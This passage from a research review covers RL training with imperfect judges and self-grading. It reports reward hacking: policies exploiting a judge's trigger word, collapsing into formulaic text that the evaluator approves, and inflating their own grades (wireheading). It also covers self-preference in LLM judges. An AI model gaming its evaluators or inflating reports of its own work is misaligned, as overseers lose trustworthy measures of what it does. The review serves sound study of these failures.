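where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative they take over. In this idealised model, noise changes the speed of learning and not its end point. Speed can still matter a great deal. Putting the table's numbers into the formula, learning is about 19 times slower at 5% accuracy than at 50%. Most of that comes from the difficulty of the task, since even a perfect judge would give a factor of 12. And if the model never produces a correct answer, no judge can help, because there is nothing to reinforce.

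Experiments broadly agree. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the test results used to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) sometimes inverted every test result in a group of attempts. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by less than one point on average, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Inverting a group reverses every advantage in it, so at a 20% rate the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Corrupting single attempts did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a 10% rate.

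A judge can also be lenient without causing runaway reward hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on test suites that accept some wrong programs but still separate correct programs from wrong ones on average. Training did not make the accepted wrong programs more common in any of the three model families tested.

### When the errors stop averaging out

Two judges can have the same false-positive rate of 10% for different reasons. One approves any wrong answer with a probability of 10%, which is the case assumed so far. The other always approves one particular kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of all wrong answers, and rejects the rest. Before training, the two have the same error rates and the same J.

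Under the second judge, the favoured kind of wrong answer always receives a reward of 1, while a correct answer receives 0.9. Training therefore moves the policy towards that kind of wrong answer. This raises the false-positive rate, because the favoured kind makes up a growing share of the wrong answers. Once that share exceeds 90%, J is negative. The judge stays the same throughout, and its accuracy before training did not predict this.

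Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that this difference matters more than the error rate. In one controlled experiment they describe, a checker for arithmetic answers also approved any answer that contained the word "python". The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a checker without this flaw. When the word worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because correct answers earned more reward.

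Language models used as judges tend to make errors that a policy can exploit. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best true score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of correct outcomes. These were single runs, and they do not show how the policy gained the judges' approval.

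### Turning "Is the answer correct?" into a number

A yes-or-no verdict throws away how sure the judge was. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, keep that information. Their method, RLME, uses "meta-questions", which are general enough to apply to every problem in a dataset. "Is the answer correct?" is one, and "Is the reasoning logically consistent?" is another. An evaluator model receives the problem, the whole solution, the final answer and a meta-question. It does not have to write a reply. The program reads off the probability it assigns to "Yes" and uses the logarithm as the reward:

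r = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ

Here pⱼₖ is the probability that evaluator j gives to the desired answer to question k, and the weights v and w are set by hand. With one evaluator and one question, the reward is r = log p. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 give rewards of −0.11, −0.69 and −4.61, so a confident "no" lowers the reward far more than mild doubt does. The advantage is the reward minus the mean reward of a group of six attempts, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean still cancels any inflation that raises all six rewards equally.

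In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model judged its own answers, using its current weights to answer a single question, "Is the answer correct?" Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. An otherwise identical run that used the true answers to determine the reward followed nearly the same curve. A frozen evaluator did about as well as one that changed with the model being trained.

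However, results with Qwen models call for some caution. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the reason, and the effect mostly did not appear in other model families. The rise in RLME is much larger, but only a run with random rewards could show how much of it came from the verdicts.

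### The late collapse

Rentschler and Roberts then ran the same experiment far past the point where accuracy levelled off. The reward kept increasing, but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions had become formulaic. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they are asked.

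In one of their examples, a restaurant offers free delivery on orders of at least $18. Danny has ordered two burgers at $3.20, two portions of fries at $1.90 and two milkshakes at $2.40. That makes $15, so he needs $3 more. The trained model gives the answer as 12 before showing any working, then puts the order total at $18 and finishes with the line 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Neat steps that end at the announced number are apparently enough for a "Yes" verdict.

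Adding more evaluators did not prevent the collapse. Averaging the log-probabilities of the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell in the end. The policy had learned templates that most of the evaluators scored highly. Stopping early would avoid the damage, but knowing when to stop requires measuring accuracy against true answers.

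### Small doses of ground truth

Showing the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the training problems did work. For those problems, the evaluation prompt included the right number before asking whether the proposed answer was correct. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when 10% of prompts were treated this way, and slipped only slightly with 1%.

Surprisingly, one prompt in a hundred can outweigh the other ninety-nine. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. Using the logarithm of the "Yes" probability as the reward may also help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the answer key a trick solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.99 and an honest one gets 0.95. The trick's reward is then 0.04 higher. With the key, the trick's probability falls to 0.01 while the honest solution's stays at 0.95,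 so the honest solution's reward is 4.55 higher. Averaged over a hundred prompts, one of which has the key, the honest solution comes out slightly ahead. Ordinary GRPO would cancel much of this lead because it divides by each group's standard deviation.

Others have found that a small amount of outside information can help a lot. *TraPO* (2025) combines labelled problems with unlabelled ones, on which it rewards the model for agreeing with itself, and comes close to fully supervised training with 10% of the labels. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), adding a verified reward on labelled problems avoided the reward hacking that could make judge-only training collapse. The researchers also tried to prevent this without labels, by asking for full reasoning and giving zero reward to any program under four lines, but these fixes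 sometimes left the model with only zero rewards, and it still collapsed.

No particular percentage is safe in general, and the 1% result comes from one model on one set of school problems. Gupta and Joshi report a case where true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) is about how to choose which problems to label. In another experiment in the survey, the policy had an easy trigger for false approval, and a fully trusted checker took over the scoring at regular intervals. The checker had to score every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

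### How far self-judging can be trusted

One argument for self-judging is that it could reduce engineering work. The Tufa Labs researchers point out that building a training environment takes a lot of engineering, and that a judge could instead assess an agent working in ordinary software. Their example is the design of a bolt, which is easy to assess by eye but tedious to write rules for.

Rentschler and Roberts add that asking an evaluator a question can reward qualities that an answer key misses. In one of their experiments, the problem came with the true answer during training and a random answer at test time. Models trained to get the right answer learned to argue for whatever number they were given, whether the reward came from a key or an evaluator. The researchers then changed the question to whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one. The model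 trained on this question scored over 80% despite the misleading numbers. In a reading task, they supplemented an exact-match reward with questions about whether the text supported the answer. This raised faithfulness to the text from 61.8% to 70.4% but lowered average accuracy on ordinary reading questions by about five points. They conclude that their method works best as a complement to verifiable rewards.

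The evidence against using a model's own judgment as the only reward has grown since. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two rewards that need no written verdict: self-certainty and agreement with the model's most common answer. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, and agreement worked only for models specialised in mathematics.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested written verdicts on the same GSM8K problems that RLME had used. Qwen3-4B trained on its own approvals while a hidden answer key recorded its true accuracy. The model had to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. If a is the true accuracy and FNR the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, the gap between approval and accuracy is

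gap = (1 − a) FPR − a FNR

which can never exceed 1 − a. A weak policy therefore leaves the most room for inflation. When the model was allowed to reason, and began at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only 9 points.

The contrast with RLME's early gains is probably due to how much each policy could improve. In Zhou's set-up, even training on true answers raised accuracy by only 3 points, so the policy could earn much more reward only by being more convincing. RLME's policy had room for 60 points of real improvement, and it collapsed after making those gains. High accuracy did not prevent the collapse, because the limit of 1 − a is low only while accuracy stays high, and accuracy fell during the RLME run.

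Zhou also made the judge much stricter without giving it the answer. When told to recompute the solution, the judge still approved 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it approved only 1.2%. A related reward, for which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, did not inflate scores in training, but accuracy did not improve either. Both methods depend on the judge being able to solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of them because it was allowed to reason and the policy was not. On programming tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong inflated scores even more when it had to commit to an answer first. Requiring the judge to solve each problem also removes the advantage of checking being easier than solving, which was the reason to expect self-judging to work without an answer key.

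## November 2025: a controlled test of grade inflation

With the judges described so far, a policy could raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge would approve. A model that writes the labels for its own reward, as in Wang and colleagues' method, can instead give itself a higher grade.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), which appeared in November 2025, measured how much this incentive inflates grades. Models may overrate their work even when nothing depends on the grade, so the experiment also included models whose self-grades did not affect their reward.

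### Wireheading

Africa and Ting call the behaviour wireheading, manipulating the measurement that produces the reward instead of doing the task. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains kept stimulating themselves and ignored food.

They treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly, and the remedy is a better measure. In wireheading, the agent controls the reading, so a better measure doesn't help until the designer takes that control away. The two are not always easy to tell apart. One of their examples of reward hacking is a robot hand that learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object, which looks a lot like interfering with the measurement. Self-grading is an extreme case because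 the program takes whatever number the model writes as the reward, so there is no instrument to trick.

### Why the top grade wins

The formal argument uses two rewards. The intended reward R*(s) depends on the true state s, such as the real quality of a summary. The implemented reward R̃(o), used in training, depends only on an observation o, such as a reported score. A task-focused action can change the observation only by changing the state, as when a better summary earns a higher score, while a manipulating action changes the observation directly.

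With rewards between 0 and 1, Africa and Ting assume that:

1. the manipulating action always earns an expected reward of 1;
2. no task-focused action earns more than r_task on average, and r_task is below 1;
3. the manipulating action is available in every state.

Their lemma states that manipulating is then worth strictly more than any task-focused action, in every state and for every discount factor γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1. The proof takes three steps:

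1. An agent that manipulates at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No step can pay more than 1, so no policy does better.
2. An agent that works honestly now and then does the best it can earns at most r_task now and γ/(1 − γ) later.
3. The difference is at least 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r_task, which equals 1 − r_task.

Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.9, constant manipulation is worth 10, and one honest step followed by manipulation is worth at most 0.2 + 9 = 9.2. With γ = 0.5, the values are 2 and at most 1.2. Manipulation is better by at least 0.8 in both cases because the rewards after the first step are the same either way.

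That cancellation depends on the third assumption, so the lemma describes an agent that nobody checks. If an auditor catches the first manipulation and sets all later rewards to zero, manipulating is worth 1 in total. Honest work at 0.2 per step is worth more, a total of 2 when γ = 0.9.

Africa and Ting apply it to a language model by defining an action as a pair (y, g), where y is the answer and g is the grade the model gives it. The reward is g. An honest grade is limited by the quality of the answer, but a grade of 1 earns 1 regardless of quality.

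The lemma does not imply that the answers get worse, because an excellent answer graded 1 gets the same reward as nonsense graded 1. It also describes only the best policy, which training may not find in a limited number of rounds. An experiment is needed to test whether the answers get worse and whether training finds that policy.

### One grade, with and without consequences

Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

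| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The name "Honest" refers to the reward; the model can still write any grade. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same two prompts, one for the answer and one for the grade. They differ only in whether the grade determines the reward, so any extra inflation under Selfgrade should come from tying the reward to the grade.

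The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. A program checked the classifications and arithmetic against the correct answers and scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words they share with a reference summary.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so the model saw each example five times. The training algorithm was REINFORCE, which is related to GRPO but simpler and older. The model made one attempt per round, and the attempt's advantage was its reward minus a running average of earlier rewards. The update covered the tokens of both the answer and the grade.

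Under Selfgrade, training can therefore raise the reward either by making high grades more likely whatever the answer, or by making the kinds of answer that the model grades highly more likely. Advocates of self-judging hope for the second, but it works only while the grades still vary with the answers. Once the model writes a 1 every time, the running average approaches 1, the advantage approaches zero, and learning stalls.

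Under Honest, training also updates the model on the grade's tokens, but the reward is the same whatever grade the model writes. These updates therefore have no consistent direction, which makes Honest a fair comparison.

### What the reward added

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average external score. On summarisation, grade inflation reached about 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, when the self-grade was the reward. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while its summaries scored about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the Control condition.

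Inflation on summarisation was 0.92 when the model controlled its reward and about 0.55 under Honest, where it gained nothing from a high grade. Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence. Control over the reward added the remaining 0.37, so quoting 0.92 alone would make the incentive's effect look more than twice as large as it was.

On sentiment, inflation was about 0.20 under Selfgrade. Under Honest, it was near zero or negative on both sentiment and arithmetic. The models were therefore not overconfident on these tasks without an incentive, and the reward accounts for essentially all of the inflation.

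Africa and Ting suggest that a model inflates its grades more on ambiguous tasks because it expects less reward from honest work on them, which makes the certain reward for a high grade more attractive. A simpler possible explanation is that, as in Zhou's experiment, the gap between grade and accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that always gives itself a 1 and classifies 80% of reviews correctly has an inflation of 0.20. The low inflation for sentiment may therefore reflect good classification more than restrained grading.

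On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades under Selfgrade but still reached an accuracy of 0.75. Llama mostly abandoned its tasks. Africa and Ting propose that a more capable model may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. However, correct answers earned no separate reward in this condition. Either Mistral could already do most of the sums and nothing pushed it to stop, or its correct answers earned higher grades early in training, when the grades still varied.

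### Two scales that do not match

The 0.55 is the weakest number in the experiment because ROUGE measures word overlap, and a score of 0.2 does not mean that a summary is 20% as good as it could be. Suppose the reference summary reads "The council approved a new bridge on Monday" and the model writes "City leaders have agreed to build another river crossing". The model's summary is good, but it shares hardly any words with the reference, so its ROUGE score is almost zero. If the model grades it 0.8, the experiment counts nearly all of that grade as inflation.

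The sentiment and arithmetic tasks do not have this problem, because each answer is right or wrong and the average grade can be compared with the share of correct answers. Without an incentive, inflation on both tasks was near zero or negative, so much of the 0.55 inflation on summaries may come from the mismatch in scales. Human ratings on the same scale as the self-grades would show how much.

The difference of 0.37 is more reliable because the mismatch affects both conditions, but it combines higher grades with worse summaries. If Llama's summaries scored about 0.20 under Honest, as they did under Control, then an inflation of 0.55 means their average grade was about 0.75. Under Selfgrade, the average grade was about 0.97 and the score 0.05. On these figures, 0.22 of the difference comes from higher grades and 0.15 from worse summaries.

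Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters are also a narrow basis for a general claim. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly. They add that removing the grade from the reward may not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating it, since a high self-assessment could still influence whether people deploy the model.

Large models can also overrate their own work without being rewarded for it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that recent large models rate their own code as more correct when they grade it right after writing it than when they see the same code in a fresh conversation.

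### What happens when the grade is only part of the reward

The lemma does not directly cover the usual agent methods, which add the self-grade to the external reward. The same reasoning extends to them easily, though. Let the total be

R = R_ext(y) + λg

where y is the work, g is a grade between 0 and 1, and λ is positive. For any given piece of work, raising the grade raises the total, so the best grade is always 1, however small λ is. Inflating an honest grade g gains λ(1 − g).

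With the grade fixed at 1, the total is R_ext(y) + λ. The λ is now a constant, so the work with the highest external reward is still the best choice. With λ = 0.5, for example:

| External score of the work | Grade | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 (honest) | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (honest) | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.1 |

The best policy does the task as well as it can and then gives itself full marks. This is much better than pure self-grading, where the model has no reason to do the task. A larger λ does not change the best policy, but it increases the reward for inflating grades relative to the reward for honest improvement. With λ = 2, poor work graded 1 gets a reward of 2.2, while good work with an honest grade gets 1.8.

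The grade itself becomes useless, however. While grades are accurate, an improvement of 0.1 in the work adds 0.1(1 + λ) to the reward. Once every grade is 1, the same improvement adds only 0.1. The grades then add a constant λ to every reward, which cancels under GRPO, so training continues on the external reward alone. Full inflation therefore doesn't necessarily damage the policy.

More damage is likely before that point, especially where external reward is sparse. In a group where every attempt fails, GRPO reinforces the attempts with the highest grades, however small λ is. The self-grade was supposed to help in these groups, but the update gives the model no incentive to do the task.

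The derivation also assumes that the model can write a 1 without changing its work. This assumption fails if the program adds up step-by-step labels, as in the earlier example of endless browsing on WebShop. Trainers can also change the incentive by rewarding accurate grades instead of high ones.

### Do models favour their own text?

A gap between a model's grade and an external score does not show that the model favours itself, because it may be just as generous to everyone. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) studies the narrower tendency of self-preference, which it defines as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or by people. "Self" here means only that the same model wrote and judged the text, whether or not it has a notion of itself.

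*Beyond the Surface* (2025) explains that the difference between the average score a model gives its own answers and the average it gives others' mixes bias with quality, since a model that writes better answers should give them higher scores. A fairer measure of grade inflation compares each score with an independent estimate of the answer's quality.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took this objection furthest in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the correct answers are known. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and that preference was usually justified. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.57% of the cases where it chose its own.

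But when its own answer was the wrong one, the same model still chose it 86% of the time. The two figures are consistent if, out of 100 such pairs, its answer is right in about 96 and wrong in about 4. The model then chooses its own answer nearly every time and is nearly always right. A judge that chose its own answer without reading either would do almost as well. A high share of justified self-preference is therefore weak evidence of good judgement when the model is usually right.

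Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. It counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge voted for its own answer than for the replacement. Over 37,448 comparisons, the difference was 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured.

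The results varied by model. On a broad set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% probability of being the better answer, only 0.3 points above the control. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's average was 54.1%, which was 20 points above the control, but it had made only 20 usable errors. GPT-4 instead favoured other models' inferior news summaries over its own by about 18 points.

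Chen and colleagues had found that judges back their own wrong answers less often if they reason at length before giving a verdict. With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that asking for reasoning had inconsistent effects and that it made some Qwen models favour their own answers more.

Models can also favor their own output when they grade with a checklist. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge one requirement at a time, such as whether a program passes a particular test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the code was its own than if it came from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 still had a low error rate overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

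Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's remaining bugs were simply harder to spot. When they compared programs that were similarly difficult for the 12 judges, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands, and zero in the easiest. This does not entirely answer the objection, because the bugs left in a model's finished code are the ones it missed while writing. Those bugs may be especially hard for that model to find later, even if other judges see them easily.

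The effect was smaller on a test of simple instructions, where most ratios were above 1 but only two were clearly above it. On medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than its usual leniency would explain. That result was based on comparison with a majority vote of five other models, so it measures disagreement with those models, not with doctors.

A cleaner test has models grade choices they made rather than text they wrote. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then graded the selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than those of others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting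 for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had supposedly made each selection. The judges scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those attributed to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this difference. In a second test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. A judge can therefore favour work labelled as its own even when it shows no preference in a blind test.

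If a model adds the same bonus to the grade of every answer it writes, the bonus cancels under GRPO, so it matters less in training than in comparisons between models. It can still do harm when a program compares the grade with a fixed pass mark, or compares the model's answers with someone else's. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not train any models to test this. A judge that misses its own mistakes is a more direct threat, because training then rewards those mistakes.

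## 2025 to 2026: rewarding a model for judging itself accurately

When a model's own grade is its reward, it gets the most reward by always giving itself the top grade. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead reward the model for a grade that matches the outcome. If the model judges its answer correct, it is rewarded for that judgement only if the answer matches the answer key. Otherwise, it would have received more reward for judging the answer incorrect.

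This approach still needs outside checks during training, because the trainer has to compare the model's grade of itself with a known outcome. The hope is that a model that learns to judge itself on problems with known answers will also judge itself well on problems without them. *RetroAgent* applies the idea to agents by rewarding them for correctly predicting whether the episode succeeded.

### RISE: solve, judge, compare, update

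*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called RISE because models trained only to reach correct answers often check their work superficially. In one example, the task was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A model with ordinary training proposed 222 and checked that it is even and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3, which shows that it is a multiple of 6 but not that it is a multiple of 30. The model trained with RISE also checked the last digit and answered 2220.

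Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A program compares the final answers with the answer key and gives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format.
2. The trainer puts some of these solutions into a new prompt that explains the scoring rules. The model writes a critique of each solution and predicts its score.
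3. The program compares the prediction with the score from step 1. A match earns 1, and a wrong prediction earns −0.5.
4. PPO updates the model on the solutions and the judgements together.

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on 8,523 mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained the same models only to solve the problems. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The last column gives the score a judge would get by calling all of the RISE model's solutions wrong.

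| Model size | Solved, ordinary training | Solved, RISE | Judged correctly, ordinary training | Judged correctly, RISE | Always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

RISE improved solving accuracy by about one point for most model sizes. The comparison with ordinary training overstates the apparently enormous gain in judging accuracy. The models with ordinary training judged correctly only slightly more often than they solved correctly, which is the pattern to expect from a judge that approves nearly everything. After RISE, the smallest model did no better than a judge that rejects everything, while the larger two beat that judge by 8 and 12 points.

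Even those margins could come largely from recognising which tests are hard. A judge that approved every answer from the 7-billion-parameter model on the two tests where the model usually succeeds, and rejected every answer on the other three, would score 69.4%, while the RISE model scored 69.2%. The MATH500 test gives better evidence of skill. The smallest model solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, whereas giving every solution the same verdict would be correct at most 54.6% of the time.

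Weighting each answer's vote by the score the model gave it also improved accuracy. With four answers per question, accuracy was higher than with a plain majority vote by 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

The model judged itself much more accurately when it had practiced on its own current solutions than when Liu and colleagues had it practice on solutions from a model that had already finished ordinary training. Its ability to solve problems was about the same either way. A model's typical mistakes change as it learns, so practice on another model's mistakes may not prepare it to judge its own.

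### Training on judgement alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, removed the reward for solving and rewarded the model only for judging its own solutions correctly. The model still wrote solutions, and a program still marked them against the answer key.

Each training batch contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that always gives the same verdict is right only half the time. The trainer discards problems on which every solution is wrong and draws on many different problems.

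The models became about as good at solving as models trained to solve. These are average scores on six mathematics tests, each after 1,000 training steps:

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

The models trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions. At 7 billion parameters, their solutions averaged about 1,150 tokens, against 4,460 for the model trained to solve. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models check their work when something looks wrong and skip checks that serve no purpose. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes more often than the untrained model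 or the one trained to solve.

Matching ordinary training did not always require a large improvement, though. On MATH500, a majority vote among the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers scored 52.2%. Training on solutions raised this to only 54.2%, and training on judgement to only 55.2%.

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to judge solutions by a different model. Judging practice raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while solving practice left it almost unchanged. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of practice led to nearly the same accuracy, 69.5% after judging and 68.8% after solving. This casts doubt on whether solving and judging stay separate skills in larger models. The experiments stop at 7 billion parameters and cover only mathematics.

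### One reward for the answer and the verdict

RISE has to generate a separate set of judgements, which takes time. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, have the model write its solution and then its verdict in a single output, which earns one reward:

| Answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0.5 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0.25 |
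| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |

Output in the wrong format also earns 0. A model cannot gain by answering badly on purpose and then admitting it, because a right answer earns at least 0.5 however the model judges it.

However, the table builds some overconfidence into the reward, because writing "Correct" can earn more on average even when the answer is probably wrong. Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Writing "Correct" earns p on average, and writing "Incorrect" earns 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.25p. The two are equal at p = 1/3, so "Correct" earns more whenever p is above 1/3. At p = 0.4, for example, "Correct" earns 0.40 and "Incorrect" earns 0.35.

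Early in training, the models called nearly all their answers correct. Their judgments became more accurate simply because more of their answers were right, which Pan and colleagues call free-riding. The models started to identify their own errors only when their problem-solving improved more slowly.

On the same five tests that Liu and colleagues used, the trained models judged 79.8%, 77.0% and 73.7% of their solutions correctly, from the smallest model to the largest. These scores fall with size, but the margin over always answering "wrong" grows from 6 to 11 to 18 points. The smallest model scores high mostly because its solutions are so often wrong. The largest model also beat the 68.1% it would have scored by giving one fixed verdict per test. The share of problems solved rose to 26.6%, 33.9% and 44.1%, slightly above RISE at each size, in 51% to 71% of the training time.

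Some of this advantage came from a separate change to the reference copy, which limits the model's drift and is normally fixed. Pan and colleagues replaced it with the current model every four passes through the data. Without this, the 3-billion-parameter model was worse than RISE at both solving and judging. The combined reward saves time, but the evidence that it teaches better judgement is mixed.

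Pan and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way could supply rewards for problems without an answer key, but they trained only on mathematics and did not try this.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

When a model labels its own answer "correct", the label doesn't distinguish 51% confidence from 99%. The model can instead report a probability q that the answer is right, but the trainer then needs a way to score q.

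Penalising the distance between a model's stated probability of being right, q, and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) can train the model to misreport its confidence. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time. Its expected penalty is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, which equals 0.3 + 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 0, so the model does best by claiming that it is certainly wrong instead of reporting 30%.

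Under a proper scoring rule, the best report is the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the distance. With a the outcome and q the reported probability, the penalty is (q − a)². For the model that is right 30% of the time, the expected penalties are:

| Reported probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 × 0² + 0.7 × 1² = 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.25 |
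| 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × 0² = 0.30 |

If p is the true probability, the expected penalty can be written as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p. The second comes from uncertainty about the outcome and is the same for any q. Claiming certainty here adds 0.7² = 0.49 to the second term's 0.21.

On its own, though, the Brier score rewards deliberate failure. An answer that is certain to be wrong has no penalty if the model reports a confidence of 0, while a real attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.21 even if the model accurately reports a confidence of 0.3.

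### Adding the Brier score to the reward for correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this problem by adding a point for a correct answer:

R = a − (q − a)²

If the model reports its true chance of success, p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². An honest attempt with a 30% chance now earns 0.09 on average, while deliberate failure earns 0. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

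This does not work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, another common one, has no upper limit on its penalty. If a model has a 30% chance of success and reports it honestly, the penalty averages 0.61, more than the average of 0.3 points it gets for correctness, so it would again score higher by failing deliberately. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for proper scoring rules with a bounded penalty, if the reward for correctness is large enough.

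They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which *Reflexion* also used. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

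The main measure was calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers when answers are grouped by confidence. With ordinary training on right and wrong answers, the model reached 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Always reporting complete confidence would give the same error, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and the error fell to 0.03.

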